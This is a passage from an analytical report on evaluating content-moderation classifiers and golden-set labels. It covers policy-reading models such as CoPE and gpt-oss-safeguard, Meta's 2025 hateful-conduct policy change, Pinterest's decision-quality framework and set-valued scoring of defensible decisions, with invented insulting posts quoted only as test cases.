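Researchers can also use a language model to test how far the text of a policy determines its labels, because they can have it label thousands of posts under policies that nobody has ever enforced. Chakrabarti and colleagues made a detailed attempt at this with CoPE, the model they trained on contradictory policies. The two lead authors, Chakrabarti and Willner, work at Zentropi, a company that sells content-labelling tools, so they have a commercial interest in the results. They have released a version of the model that anyone can download.

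The method needs policies that give clear answers. Under a vague rule against offensive content about protected groups, a model could do well by guessing what most people find offensive, without reading the rule closely. The team therefore gave every policy the same format: a definition, lists of violations and exceptions, and some borderline examples. They used only English text and avoided rules that depend on whether a claim is true or what its author intended.

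To find out whether a policy was clear enough, they used a procedure they call "binocular labeling":

1. The team wrote a policy by hand.
2. A language model, Claude 3 Opus, changed the wording as much as it could while keeping the meaning. The team tidied up the result.
3. SafetyKit, a labelling tool that runs on GPT-4, labelled a set of texts under the reworded policy and then labelled them again under the original.
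4. Where the two labels differed, people decided which was more faithful to the original policy. They set aside the texts whose labels matched.
5. The team revised the policy to clear up the problems they had found, and repeated the process until the F1 between the two sets of labels was above 0.9.
6. People corrected the remaining mismatches, and the results became the ground truth for training.

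Rewording a policy without changing its meaning shouldn't change any labels, so a changed label suggests that the policy is unclear about that text. Suppose the generalisations policy prohibits "demeaning generalisations" and the reworded version prohibits "sweeping statements that belittle a group". If the tool allows "Ruritanians can't drive" under one version and flags it under the other, the policy probably needs a line about such jokes.

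An F1 of 0.9 still leaves some disagreement. If the tool flags 100 texts under each version, it flags 90 texts under both, 10 only under the original, and 10 only under the rewording.

The team then wrote policies that contradicted each other. For each subject, they wrote four variants of a moderate policy, ranging from very permissive to very strict. For some subjects, they also made three to five versions of each with small changes, such as removing one protected group from the list. A single text could therefore have opposite labels under two policies that differed by a few words. The model only has to learn what each policy requires, and Chakrabarti and colleagues say it is "immaterial to the training process" whether any of the policies is wise.

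The procedure is good at finding ambiguous wording, but matching labels can still be wrong. The same tool labelled the texts both times, so it could have made the same mistake with both versions of a policy, and the reviewers, who concentrated on mismatches, could have missed it. Chakrabarti and colleagues also define a clear policy as one on which human readers agree with an F1 of at least 0.9, but the procedure measures the consistency of a program's labels. People who read the policy independently might find ambiguities in wording that the program applies the same way every time.

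### How well CoPE followed new policies

The team tested CoPE on texts and policy variants that they had kept out of its training data. They compared it with GPT-4o, a general model from OpenAI, and with two models built for safety classification. The table shows the F1 scores, with a dash where the team considered a subject outside a model's categories.

| Subject | CoPE | GPT-4o | ShieldGemma | Llama Guard 3 |
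|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Hate speech (outside dataset) | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Toxicity | 0.90 | 0.75 | – | – |
| Sexual content | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| Self-harm | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Harassment | 0.73 | 0.30 | 0.52 | – |

CoPE matched or beat the other models on every subject in the table. It could hardly have done so well on the team's own tests without using the policy text. But the unseen policies were variants of ones it had trained on, with the same format and authors. The results show that CoPE can apply a new policy that falls between a permissive one and a strict one. They are weaker evidence that it could follow the policy of a platform that writes its rules differently.

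CoPE's advantage disappeared on Ethos, the outside dataset, where all four models scored between 0.82 and 0.84. These included ShieldGemma and Llama Guard, which the team classes as fixed-category models, although both accept written definitions. If models that rely mostly on their built-in categories do almost as well as CoPE, Ethos probably isn't much of a test of how well a model reads a policy.

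CoPE did worst on harassment, with a precision of 0.69 and a recall of 0.78. The team doesn't know whether harassment is harder to judge or whether the labels were inconsistent. One possible reason is that harassment often depends on who is writing to whom and what they have said before, which a single text may not show. GPT-4o did much worse because it found only 17% of the violations, although it flagged nothing wrongly.

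The comparison models all date from 2024, so the table is weak evidence of how CoPE would compare with current ones. CoPE also outputs only a 0 or a 1, with no reasons that anyone could check. Its label may be correct under the policy, but a defensible decision also needs reasons. Chakrabarti and colleagues list explanations as future work.

### Models that explain their decisions

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) contrasts models that read a policy with traditional classifiers. A traditional classifier is not given the policy and must infer what it prohibits from thousands of labelled examples, so developers must retrain the classifier when the policy changes. The gpt-oss-safeguard model takes a policy and a piece of content together, reasons about them in writing and then gives a verdict, so a developer can change the rules by editing the policy.

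OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes a test in which the models received several policies at once. OpenAI counted an answer as correct only if it matched the golden set's labels for every policy. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model was correct on 46.3% of the items and the smaller one on 43.6%, compared with 52.2% for Safety Reasoner, a similar tool that OpenAI uses internally.

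These figures understate accuracy on individual policies, because a single mistake makes the whole answer wrong. A model that was right 90% of the time on each of seven policies, with independent errors, would get all seven right 48% of the time. OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies, so the accuracy on each one is unknown. Both versions had an F1 of 0.83 on a public moderation dataset that OpenAI released in 2022.

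OpenAI reports that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better than gpt-oss-safeguard. It also warns that gpt-oss-safeguard's written reasoning may include invented content that doesn't reflect the policy it was given, so a developer would have to check that reasoning against the policy before using it to defend a decision. Developers can't do this check with CoPE, because its output includes no reasoning.

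Other developers have since balanced speed and explanation differently. SingGuard, a model for text and images, can give a quick verdict or go through the rules one by one, and it names the rule that a post breaks (*SingGuard*, 2026). PolicyLM, a small model from the company Musubi, returns only a score between 0 and 1 for each category in a policy. Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak (2026) say in *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models* that this makes it fast enough for live chat. OpenAI's model also remains in use, and in March 2026 OpenAI published ready-made teenage safety policies for it, covering subjects such as graphic violence and dangerous challenges.

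Newer tests try to separate following a policy from recognising unpleasant content. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) tested existing models on the same images under different rules and found that they often recognised risky content but didn't reliably follow a changed policy. *SafePyramid* (2026) requires a model to name every rule a conversation breaks, which is harder than giving a yes-or-no verdict because a model can correctly report a violation while citing the wrong rule.

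### Different readings of Bluesky's policy

The Bluesky benchmark tests models on a real platform's policy. In a September 2026 study, Majumdar and colleagues varied how much of that policy the models received. Some instructions contained only the short label definitions, about 240 words in all. Others added the community guidelines, which explain the platform's principles, or detailed rules and exceptions, or both. Adding the detailed rules roughly halved the share of posts that models flagged and raised F1 by up to 25%.

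This resembles Röttger's result. With only short definitions, the models had to fill in the gaps, and they flagged far more posts than the human annotators had. The team wrote the detailed rules itself with the help of an AI model, mainly from Hive's documentation, and did not use the unpublished rules that Bluesky's moderators follow. The added detail brought the models closer to the researchers' labels, but it may not have brought them closer to Bluesky's intentions.

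Gemini 3.5 labelled posts almost as well from past decisions as from detailed rules. Its F1 on random posts was 0.59 when it saw ten typical examples of posts that Bluesky had given each label, and 0.60 when it had the full written policy. This fits Dworkin's idea that earlier decisions help to determine what a rule requires. But examples were slower and more expensive to use, and some other models did worse with them than with rules.

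Models built for safety did not follow Bluesky's policy better than general ones. Given the full policy, Llama Guard 4 had an F1 of 0.24 on random posts, while the general model Meta had built it from reached 0.44. Shieldstral had an F1 of 0.13 and flagged 34% of the random posts, although the annotators judged only 2.7% unsafe. Its developers had trained it on pairs of neighbouring definitions, a method much like CoPE's, so such training doesn't guarantee that a model will apply a real platform's policy well.

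The team also compared how two models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, applied the same policy. The models gave most posts the same label. When they disagreed about posts that Bluesky had moderated, they tended to cite different parts of the policy. For example, when Gemma labelled a post "rude" and Qwen labelled it safe, Gemma more often cited the definition of "rude" and Qwen the exceptions. They also disagreed about a crude sexual insult about Christ, which Gemma labelled "intolerance" because it targeted Christian beliefs and Qwen labelled "rude" because of its language.

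Two of the researchers then judged these disagreements independently. For each post, they decided which model had made the better decision and which had found better support in the policy for its decision. They could choose either model, both or neither. They agreed only weakly, with a kappa of 0.27 for the decisions and 0.25 for the support. For the post about Christ, one researcher chose both models on each question and the other preferred Gemma.

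These figures are far below the kappa of 0.813 for the benchmark's labels, but the two tasks are very different. The benchmark includes thousands of easy posts, while the researchers judged posts on which two capable models had already disagreed. They also had four answers to choose from and were not professional moderators. The figures therefore don't show that Bluesky's policy leaves most posts undecided.

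Some of the disputed posts still had a better answer. When Gemma labelled a post "sexual" and Qwen labelled it "porn", the researchers preferred Gemma's decision 89% of the time. But when one model called a post rude and the other called it safe, they agreed on which decision was better in only 40% of cases, and on which the policy better supported in 60%.

The annotators had also disagreed about these kinds of post when the team made the benchmark, and most of their disagreements involved rudeness, intolerance or threats. They initially disagreed about 163 of the 1,000 posts that Bluesky had moderated. A third annotator settled all 163, so each post had a single label. The policy may have supported both labels about equally well for some of these posts, but a model that chose the label the third annotator rejected would still lose marks.

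## What records does a defensible label need, and what happens when the policy changes?

A later reader can't tell from a single label, like those the third annotator left on the disputed Bluesky posts, whether everyone agreed on it or one vote decided it, or which part of the policy it rests on. A decision is defensible only if other people can check the reasons for it, so the reasons need to be written down.

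The Oversight Board, which reviews some of Meta's moderation decisions, examined a post that two of the company's reviewers had wrongly removed under its rules on dangerous organisations, even though the rules made an exception for reporting. Meta could not explain the error because it required moderators only to classify content, not to record their reasons. The two reviewers may have overlooked the exception, misread the post or received poor training, and each has a different remedy.

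### What a stranger needs to see

Suppose a test set contains the charity's post, which quotes the insult about Ruritanians to show what they put up with. The label is "does not violate". A record that let a stranger check this label might look like this:

| Entry | What the record contains |
|---|---|
| Content | The full post as it stood on 1 March, with its image |
| Context shown | The account's name and profile, but no replies |
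| Policy version | Generalisations policy, version 1, with the internal guidance of 10 February |
| Clause and reason | "Demeaning generalisations" does not apply, because the charity quotes the insult to condemn it |
| Labeller | Annotator 14, trained on version 1, labelled on 4 March |
| Disagreement | Annotator 9 chose "violates" without seeing the profile, and changed the label after seeing it |

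Most of these entries cover questions that researchers already ask about whole datasets. A datasheet is a standard set of questions that the makers of a dataset answer for its users. *Datasheet codebook for dataset annotation* (Wang, Koneru and colleagues, 2025) provides one for datasets of online abuse. Its questions cover what definitions and context the annotators received, whether their instructions matched the platform's policy, when the team collected and labelled the data, who the annotators were, and which items they disagreed about and why. For a label that someone may have to defend, most of the answers have to be specific to the item. For example, a note that annotators "usually" saw the author's profile doesn't show whether they saw the charity's profile.

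Some mistakes can't be detected without such records. TSPA's *Content Moderation Quality Assurance*, a guide from the Trust and Safety Professional Association, sorts moderation errors into four groups. The first two are acting on a post that should have stayed up and leaving up a post that called for action. The third is choosing the wrong action or the wrong policy. For example, a moderator who removes the stranger's post as a threat of violence is right to remove it but has applied the wrong policy. In a dataset that records only "removed", this decision would count as correct. The fourth group covers technical errors, including decisions that were right on the information available but were made with some information missing. Annotator 9's first label was reasonable for someone who could not see that the author was a charity, but it would look careless without the entry on context.

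Software can fill in the versions, dates and context automatically, so the reason is the only entry that takes the annotator much work. How detailed it must be depends on the rule. Chakrabarti and colleagues point out that platforms mostly don't allow frontline reviewers to use discretion and write their rules to leave as little room for it as possible. Naming the clause is enough for a comment that breaks a length limit, but for the charity's post the annotator also has to explain why the clause doesn't apply, since its words seem to fit.

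### The set that scores everyone else

TSPA describes two ways to check reviewers' work. A platform can have someone review a sample of past decisions again, or it can add posts with known answers to the normal queue and compare reviewers' decisions with those answers. Both methods require treating someone's answer as correct. In the second, the answers come from a golden set. But old posts in the set may not resemble what reviewers see now, and a reviewer may recognise a test post if, for example, its author's history is missing.

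*Introducing the Ground Truth Maturity Framework* (Zhang, Hofleitner and colleagues, 2022) sets out how teams at Meta should assess ground truth data. A team must first write down what it intends to measure, how it currently measures it and which model will use the results. It then goes through seven steps, checking for obvious faults in how it collected the labels and whether the data are representative, accurate, reliable, sufficient in quantity, recent enough and worth their cost.

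The framework separates accuracy, how close labels are to the true values, from reliability, how similar the results are when people repeat the measurement. The main example is a classifier that separates teenagers from adults on Instagram. A team could check the ages people give in a survey against their government IDs, which would serve as the golden set. An ID rests on a birth record, but a golden set of moderation labels has no such outside record, so trust in it depends more on knowing who made it, how they worked and what reasons they gave.

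Zhang, Hofleitner and colleagues, discussing whether data are recent enough, contrast dates of birth, which never change, with cities of residence, which do. The label "violates the current policy" can go out of date like a city of residence, even if nothing about the post changes. Naming the policy version, as in "violates version 1", makes the label as fixed as a date of birth.

### How Pinterest checks decisions

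*Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026) describes a working system built around a golden set. The system starts by ranking sources of labels by how much Pinterest trusts them. Policy experts, who write the policy and make the final decision on what it means, rank highest. Highly trained specialists come next, followed by experienced reviewers who supervise others. The lowest rank is for labellers that Pinterest can afford to use in large numbers, including ordinary reviewers, language models and older classifiers.

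The system then works as follows:

1. A register holds every policy, its labels and its versions. The system ties each label to one version, which nobody can edit afterwards.
2. A program selects content for the specialists to label. It estimates how closely each candidate resembles items already in the golden set and favours the least similar, so that the specialists don't spend their time on near-copies.
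3. The specialists label the selected items and settle difficult cases. Pinterest adds the results to the golden set and publishes it internally as a new, fixed version.
4. Each new version triggers an automatic test of the other labellers, both human and machine.

The program measures variety by sorting images into 256 broad visual groups and counting how many of those groups appear in the golden set. By design, the set has a higher proportion of rare and difficult content than the site, so a classifier's precision on the set differs from the precision users experience.

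The test measures reliability and correctness. Reliability is how consistently labellers agree with each other, measured by kappa. Correctness is how well their labels match the specialists' labels, measured by precision, recall and several related scores.

Tian and colleagues report results for adult content relative to a single non-expert reviewer. A majority vote of three non-experts had recall 4.0 percentage points higher and precision 2.5 points higher. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with instructions meant to balance the two kinds of error, had recall 22.5 points higher, but the share of permitted items it wrongly flagged was also 47.7 points higher. These were 2025 models, so the results are weak evidence about current ones. Because the baseline is secret, outsiders can't tell how good any of the labellers were in absolute terms.

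Fixed versions also help detect changes in the software. Pinterest periodically gives the same model the same instructions and the same version of the golden set. The content and the correct answers are constant, so a large change in the score must come from the software. Researchers who had run this check on Perspective API could have noticed Jigsaw's unannounced retraining much sooner.

### When labellers agree with each other but not with the experts

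Suppose ten posts quote insults to condemn them, as the charity's post does. If three annotators mark all ten as violations and the golden set labels none of them as violations, the annotators have perfect agreement but zero accuracy.

Low agreement between annotators limits how accurate their labels can be. If each post has one correct label and two annotators disagree on 30% of posts, at least one of them is wrong about each of those posts, so their average accuracy can't be higher than 85%.

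Tian and colleagues take low agreement as a sign of an ambiguous policy or ineffective training. When agreement is high but correctness is low, they suspect that the labellers have all misunderstood the policy in the same way, and suggest retraining them on the part they got wrong. The ten posts fit this diagnosis if, for example, the training materials never mentioned quotation.

But the annotators might also be applying an earlier version of the policy, which a record of their training would show. Or the experts may be relying on something the policy doesn't contain. Tian and colleagues want the golden set to reflect the *intent* of the written policy, and the people who wrote a policy may remember intentions they never wrote down. If trained readers keep arriving independently at another reading, it may be a reasonable one. On the policy-judgement view, both labels are then correct, and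 the company should rewrite the policy before it retrains anyone. The scores are the same in all of these cases, so someone has to read the annotators' reasons to find out which case applies.

### Mapping a change before making it

When Pinterest changes a policy, its specialists first relabel the existing golden set under the new wording. Tian and colleagues call the difference between the old and new labels the "policy delta", and draw it as a diagram showing how many items moved from one label to another. Policy teams can study the diagram before anyone changes a classifier or its instructions. If they meant to permit jokes about driving but find that the new wording also permits comparing people to cockroaches, they can correct it before it affects users.

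In the second stage, Pinterest tests all its labellers again, using only the new labels as the standard.

A policy change can alter a large share of the labels on a single subject. In *Case as Judge*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 50,000 posts about hostility between men and women from the Chinese social network Xiaohongshu (RedNote). When the policy changed, 10,000 of them received different labels. The team built the collection to test adaptation to new policies, so one in five is not an estimate of how many labels would change for ordinary content. *Case as Judge* defines accuracy at time *t* as the probability that a system's output matches the correct label under the policy then in force.

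One moderation system labels new posts by comparing them with past decisions, without reading the policy. It summarises a post, keeping the riskiest phrases word for word, and finds the 16 most similar cases in its library. Each case that is similar enough counts as a vote for its own label. To apply a new policy, people edit the library, for instance by relabelling cases, without changing the underlying models. Each case also includes the reason for the original decision, which auditors can read but which doesn't affect the vote. That reason explains the old case, so an auditor still has to judge whether the new post resembles it in the ways that matter. If someone updates a label but not the reason, the library will contain a decision under one policy with a justification from another.

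### The same classifier, before and after

A policy change can make a classifier less precise on a test set even if the classifier stays the same. Suppose 200 of 1,000 test posts violate version 1 of a policy, and a classifier flags 200 posts, 160 of them correctly. Version 2 then permits 60 of the 200 violating posts, including 50 that the classifier had flagged. Only 110 of its 200 flags are now correct.

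| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Violating posts | 200 | 140 |
| Flagged posts | 200 | 200 |
| Flagged posts that violate | 160 | 110 |
| Precision | 80% | 55% |
| Recall | 80% | 79% |
| F1 | 0.80 | 0.65 |

The classifier still flags exactly the same posts and predicts version 1 labels as well as before. But it is worse at enforcing the platform's rules, because the platform now allows 50 of the posts the classifier flags. An engineer who saw only the two F1 scores might look for a software fault or a change in users' behaviour, and find neither.

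Scoring the other 940 posts separately makes the cause clear, because their labels are the same under both versions. The classifier flags 150 of them and is right about 110, so its F1 on these posts is 0.76 before and after. If that figure had fallen too, something besides the policy would have changed. Tian and colleagues think testing against the new labels is enough to detect such a decline, since mistakes on rules that are still valid lower the overall score. In this example, though, the policy change alone lowers that score by 0.15, so a small further decline could be easy to miss.

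A policy change can also reverse the ranking of two classifiers. Suppose a rival flags 160 posts, 120 of them correctly under version 1, for an F1 of 0.67. If it flagged only 10 of the newly permitted posts, its F1 rises to 0.73 under version 2, and it overtakes the first classifier without having been improved.

Leaving the old labels in place causes the opposite mistake. A new classifier that followed version 2 perfectly would flag 140 posts. Scored against the version 1 labels, it would appear to miss 60 violations, and its F1 would be 0.82. A developer who trusted that score might train it to remove posts that the new policy permits.

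The public dataset *HateModerate* (2023) contains about 7,600 examples for testing whether hate-speech detectors follow Facebook's 41 guidelines as they stood in November 2022. Meta has since rewritten those guidelines, so later researchers need the date to know which version the labels follow.

### Meta's change of January 2025

On 7 January 2025, Meta replaced its hate speech policy with one on "hateful conduct". Meta's *Hateful Conduct* gives the current text and a log of additions and deletions, so a reader can apply both versions to the same posts. The policy has two tiers, and Tier 1 covers the most severe attacks. Both tiers protect people from attacks based on characteristics such as national origin, religion and sex, but only Tier 1 protects them from attacks for being immigrants.

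The table shows how several invented posts would fare under the published wording.

| Post | Before 7 January 2025 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| "Ruritanians are dishonest" | Violates | Violates |
| "Ruritanians are thieves" | Violates (Tier 1) | Violates (Tier 2) |
| "Immigrants are thieves" | Violates (Tier 1) | Apparently permitted |
| "There's no such thing as a Ruritanian" | Violates | Apparently permitted |
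| "Women are crazy" | Violates | Permitted |
| "I despise Ruritanians" | Violates | Unclear |

The original Ruritanian post violates both versions of the policy, but under different clauses. The old version prohibited generalisations about moral character, such as calling a group liars, and the new one prohibits insults about character, including allegations of dishonesty. The label is still correct, but its record needs to cite the new clause.

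The posts about thieves show how moving a rule can change some labels and not others. Meta took accusations of ordinary crime out of Tier 1 and put "basic criminality" among the Tier 2 insults. The policy still protects Ruritanians from the accusation because Tier 2 covers national origin, but it no longer seems to protect immigrants as such.

The last post is harder to label. In the introduction to the new policy, Meta says it removes "expressions of contempt or disgust". But the detailed list no longer includes "I despise" or "I hate", and now covers only expressions suggesting that the target makes people sick. An annotator could defend either label from the public text, although the answer was clear under the old version.

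A list of deletions from a policy is a poor substitute for relabelling actual posts under the new version. *Meta removes many hate speech protections* (Schneider, 2025) lists content as newly allowed by Meta, using records from Open Terms Archive, which tracks changes to online services' terms. The list includes comparing Black people to farm equipment, but The Independent noticed that Meta had deleted that example from one clause and added it to another. The list also includes calling groups filthy, which the old policy banned, but the new policy still prohibits insults about "dirtiness".

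### The part of the policy that users can't see

The Independent also pointed out that the public document only summarises the rules that moderators apply, which are much more detailed and usually secret. Some of them leaked within days. Platformer's *Inside Meta’s dehumanizing new speech policies for trans people* published examples that Meta had told moderators to leave up, including "Women are crazy" and denials that transgender people exist. Allowing those denials confirms that Meta had dropped the old ban on them rather than moved it to another clause.

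Hidden guidance can also make a policy change look larger than it was. The Oversight Board's *Gender Identity Debate Videos* (2025) concerns two videos about transgender women and girls, one filmed in a women's bathroom and the other at a girls' athletics championship. Before January 2025, the public policy prohibited calls to exclude people from spaces because of their gender, except for health and support groups. But the internal guidance for moderators already permitted calls for exclusion from sports, so someone comparing only the public texts would wrongly conclude that the correct label for these calls changed to "permitted" in January.

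Before January, Meta permitted calls for exclusion from bathrooms only if a case reached its internal teams. An ordinary reviewer who removed such a call was following the rules, and so was an internal team that left a similar one up. An outsider checking either decision would need to know whether an ordinary reviewer or an internal team made it. Since January, Meta has instructed all reviewers to leave such calls up.

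According to the same Oversight Board decision, Meta applies updated policies to everything on its platforms, however old. The Board therefore judged both posts twice, once under the rules at the time of posting and once under the new ones. The first judgement shows whether Meta should have removed the posts at the time, and the second whether it should remove them today. A dataset that overwrites old labels when the policy changes keeps only the second judgement.

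### Did Meta's enforcement get better?

According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company halved its enforcement mistakes in the United States between the last quarter of 2024 and the end of March 2025. Meta estimated that one or two in every ten removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes.

Meta changed its enforcement at the same time as its policy. It switched off some automated systems, required more confidence before removing content and relied more on user reports for less serious violations. SMEX, a digital rights organisation, argues that Meta made fewer mistakes partly because it was looking for fewer violations. The policy change alone might have produced more mistakes, as it did for the classifier in the worked example.

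SMEX has a point about the number of mistakes. If a platform makes 1,000 removals with 150 mistakes, and later 500 removals with 75 mistakes, it has halved its mistakes but its precision is still 85%. Meta's precision may have risen too, though, since raising the threshold for removal usually eliminates the most doubtful removals first. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put worldwide precision at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. These figures are difficult to compare with December 2024, because a removal that was correct then could be a mistake under the new policy. Meta could make a fair comparison by relabelling a sample of the 2024 removals under the 2025 rules.

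Scores can also change because reviewers apply the same policy differently. In Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the measured prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributes the apparent increase to better reviewer training and new review procedures, which affected how reviewers labelled the samples. Meta plans to use AI tools to measure prevalence in later reports, which could shift the figures again.

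If the old and new labellers both labelled the same sample during such a change, the difference between their results would show how much of the increase came from the labelling. Pinterest has moved its prevalence measurements from majority votes of three reviewers to a language model, which cut the cost more than thirtyfold. The company regularly tests the model against the golden set so that it doesn't mistake a decline in the model's performance for a change in what users post.

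### What records can't do

An annotator might label the charity's post "violates" and write: "Version 1, demeaning generalisations. The post calls a nationality lazy and dishonest." The record includes the policy version, the clause and a reason, and everything in it is true. But the annotator misread the post by ignoring that the charity was quoting the insult to condemn it. An auditor who only checked that the form was complete would approve the label, while one who read the reason alongside the post and the policy would quickly see the problem.

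An annotator's written reason may not be the real one. An annotator in a hurry can decide first and then pick a clause that fits. OpenAI warns of a similar problem with its model, whose written reasoning may not reflect the policy it was given. This matters most when finding out why someone made a mistake, because the stated reason may lead investigators to the wrong cause. It matters less when deciding whether a label is defensible, which depends on whether the argument holds.

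Even full records do not always settle a dispute. In the Oversight Board's case about the two videos, the captions described a transgender woman and a transgender girl as males who think they are female. The old policy prohibited statements denying that a protected group exists. Most members of the Board thought that this required a more categorical claim, such as that nobody is transgender. A minority thought that the captions did deny the group's existence, because they treated all transgender identities as a delusion. Both sides had the posts, the exact wording of the rule and Meta's explanation of how it applied the rule. They disagreed about how explicit a statement must be to count as a denial.

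Outsiders seldom have that much information. Chakrabarti and colleagues note that platforms rarely release the internal test sets they use to check their systems. Even a researcher with a complete set of labels and clause numbers can't fully check them if the guidance for interpreting those clauses is secret.

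## How should a classifier be scored when a policy allows more than one decision?

In the Oversight Board's case about the two videos, the majority and the minority may both have read the rule reasonably. If so, both labels are correct on the policy-judgement view, and a test that accepts only one would count some correct decisions as errors.

### A faultless classifier with an F1 of 0.88

Suppose a test set contains 1,000 posts under the generalisations policy. Removal is the only defensible decision for 60 of them, including the stranger's post, and approval is the only defensible decision for 900. The other 40 resemble "Ruritanians can't drive" and fall in Hart's penumbra, so a reasonable reading of the policy supports either decision. The test set's makers vote on each of the 40 and label 20 as violations and 20 as permitted.

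A classifier removes all 60 clear violations, approves all 900 permitted posts and removes 20 of the 40 doubtful ones. The votes on the doubtful posts can't be predicted from the policy, so only 10 of those 20 removals match the labels. The classifier therefore has 70 correct flags, 10 false ones and 10 misses, for an F1 of 0.88, although every decision was defensible.

Another classifier could get a higher F1 by learning how the voters tend to decide doubtful posts. If it matched the vote on 38 of the 40 doubtful posts but missed 6 of the clear violations, its F1 would be about 0.95. A developer who chose by F1 would pick this classifier despite the clear violations it missed.

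Set-valued scoring avoids this. Each post gets a set of defensible decisions, which may contain removal, approval or both, and a decision counts as correct if it is in the set:

score = decisions that are in their post's set ÷ all decisions

The first classifier now scores 100% and the rival 99.4%. This method also differs from scoring against the spread of opinion, because the set contains the decisions the policy supports, regardless of how many people prefer each one.

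A single label can be of little use for scoring a classifier when moderators disagree. Alipour and colleagues gave six language models a Reddit community's rules and a comment, and compared each model's decision with the moderators' last recorded action. They scored the models by macro-F1, the average of the F1 for removals and the F1 for approvals. The best model scored 0.61 on undisputed comments that only people had handled, but 0.51 on comments that human moderators had disputed among themselves. The test set had equal numbers of removals and approvals, so a coin toss would score about 0.50. Some of the disputes corrected plain mistakes, so only one decision was defensible. In the others, a model's score depended on which moderator had acted last.

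### Asking annotators for every reasonable answer

Someone has to decide what goes in each set of acceptable decisions. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) proposes asking annotators to mark every answer they consider reasonable, rather than choose just one. The paper calls the marked answers a "response set".

When annotators must choose one decision, their votes don't show which decisions they consider defensible. Suppose seven of ten annotators label "Ruritanians can't drive" as permitted. Seven may think only approval is defensible and three only removal, or all ten may find both defensible, with seven leaning towards approval. Guerdan and colleagues prove that even perfectly careful annotators' single choices don't reveal which answers each of them finds reasonable, unless the question includes an option, such as "maybe",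 for people who find both reasonable. In their simulations, one answer per item with such an option was as useful for choosing between models as three answers without it.

They also tested which of five language models could best stand in for human raters in judging whether comments are toxic. Each rater had given only one answer, so the team had to assume what share of those who chose "not toxic" or "hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic". They then counted a comment as toxic if at least half of its raters would accept that label. When they assumed that none of the raters who chose another answer would have accepted "toxic", Claude Sonnet 3.5 was the best choice and matched the raters' decisions on 61% of comments. When they assumed that 40% would have, Claude matched on only 42% of comments and Mistral Small matched on all of them.

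Under the first assumption, though, Mistral Small had matched the raters on just 6% of comments. The most likely explanation is that it called almost everything toxic and the second assumption made almost everything count as toxic. Changing the standard can therefore change which model scores best, and the new top scorer may be a model that gives the same answer every time. The paper's final version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, covers 11 rating tasks and 9 commercial models. Choosing a model by its agreement with single answers could select one that performed 31% worse than the model chosen with response sets.

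### Reddit's auditing model

Response sets take a lot of annotators' time. In *Escaping the Agreement Trap*, O'Herlihy and Català (2026), both of Reddit, use a language model to judge what the rules support. They applied their method to more than 193,000 decisions a classifier had made about past Reddit content. None of these decisions affected users.

Reddit has rules for the whole platform, and each community adds its own. The auditing model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, receives the content, both sets of rules, examples of the community's past decisions and the classifier's proposed decision. It doesn't choose a decision itself. It writes down, in this order:

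1. the reasoning that leads from the rules to the proposed decision
2. the rule that the decision rests on
3. how much weight past decisions carry (high, medium or low)
4. whether the rules could also support the opposite decision
5. how defensible the decision is

The model has to cite a rule before it gives a verdict, which makes it harder to reach one without looking at the text. There are three possible verdicts:

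- **Robustly defensible:** an explicit rule directly and unambiguously authorises the decision.
- **Plausibly defensible:** the rules are ambiguous about the case but could reasonably support the decision.
- **Indefensible:** no explicit rule authorises the decision, the content actually complies with the cited rule, or the reasoning relies on ideas that the rules don't contain.

Under the generalisations policy, removing the stranger's post would be robustly defensible, and removing "Ruritanians can't drive" would be plausibly defensible. Removing "The Ruritanian government is dishonest" would be indefensible.

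O'Herlihy and Català calculate two figures from these audits:

Defensibility Index = robustly or plausibly defensible decisions ÷ all decisions

Ambiguity Index = decisions whose opposite the rules could also support ÷ all decisions

The proposed targets are a Defensibility Index of at least 90% and an Ambiguity Index of at most 15%. Both are needed because a policy as vague as "Do not post toxic comments" makes almost any decision defensible, and the Ambiguity Index is meant to reveal that vagueness.

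The Ambiguity Index is an imperfect measure of ambiguity because it also counts plain mistakes. If a decision is wrong, the opposite decision is right, so the auditor should report that the rules support the opposite. It did so for 86% to 91% of the decisions it labelled indefensible. In one run on a random sample, the index was 22.2%, and about 7 percentage points of that came from indefensible decisions. The index also leaves out about 40% of the decisions labelled plausibly defensible, a verdict meant for cases where the rules are ambiguous, because the auditor reported that the rules could not support the opposite. A better measure would have the auditor assess removal and approval separately for every post and count the posts where both are defensible.

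### What the gap measures

The main results come from a random sample of ordinary traffic from 398 communities and a sample the paper calls balanced, which deliberately includes more contested cases. A miss is an approval of something a moderator had removed.

| | Random sample | Balanced sample |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 26,902 | 19,899 |
| F1 against moderators' decisions | 45.7% | 54.3% |
| Defensibility Index | 92.3% | 87.3% |
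| Ambiguity Index | 18.3% | 24.9% |
| Misses that the auditor found defensible | 79.8% | 80.6% |

The gap between F1 and the Defensibility Index is 46.6 points in the random sample and 33 in the balanced one. O'Herlihy and Català call this gap the penalty of the "Agreement Trap", meaning that scoring against moderators' labels marks a classifier down for following the rules.

Much of the gap arises because the Defensibility Index counts every correct approval, while F1 leaves them out. On a site where most content is harmless, easy approvals raise the index but don't change F1. F1 also depends heavily on the sample. When Majumdar and colleagues gave Llama 4 the full Bluesky policy, its F1 was 0.44 on random posts and 0.92 on posts that Bluesky had already moderated. A low F1 on ordinary traffic therefore doesn't by itself indicate that the labels are at fault.

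Plain agreement, the share of decisions on which the classifier and the moderator matched, is the fairer comparison for the 87.3% figure. In the balanced sample they disagreed on 6,760 of the 19,899 decisions, so they agreed on about 66%. That makes the gap about 21 points rather than 33.

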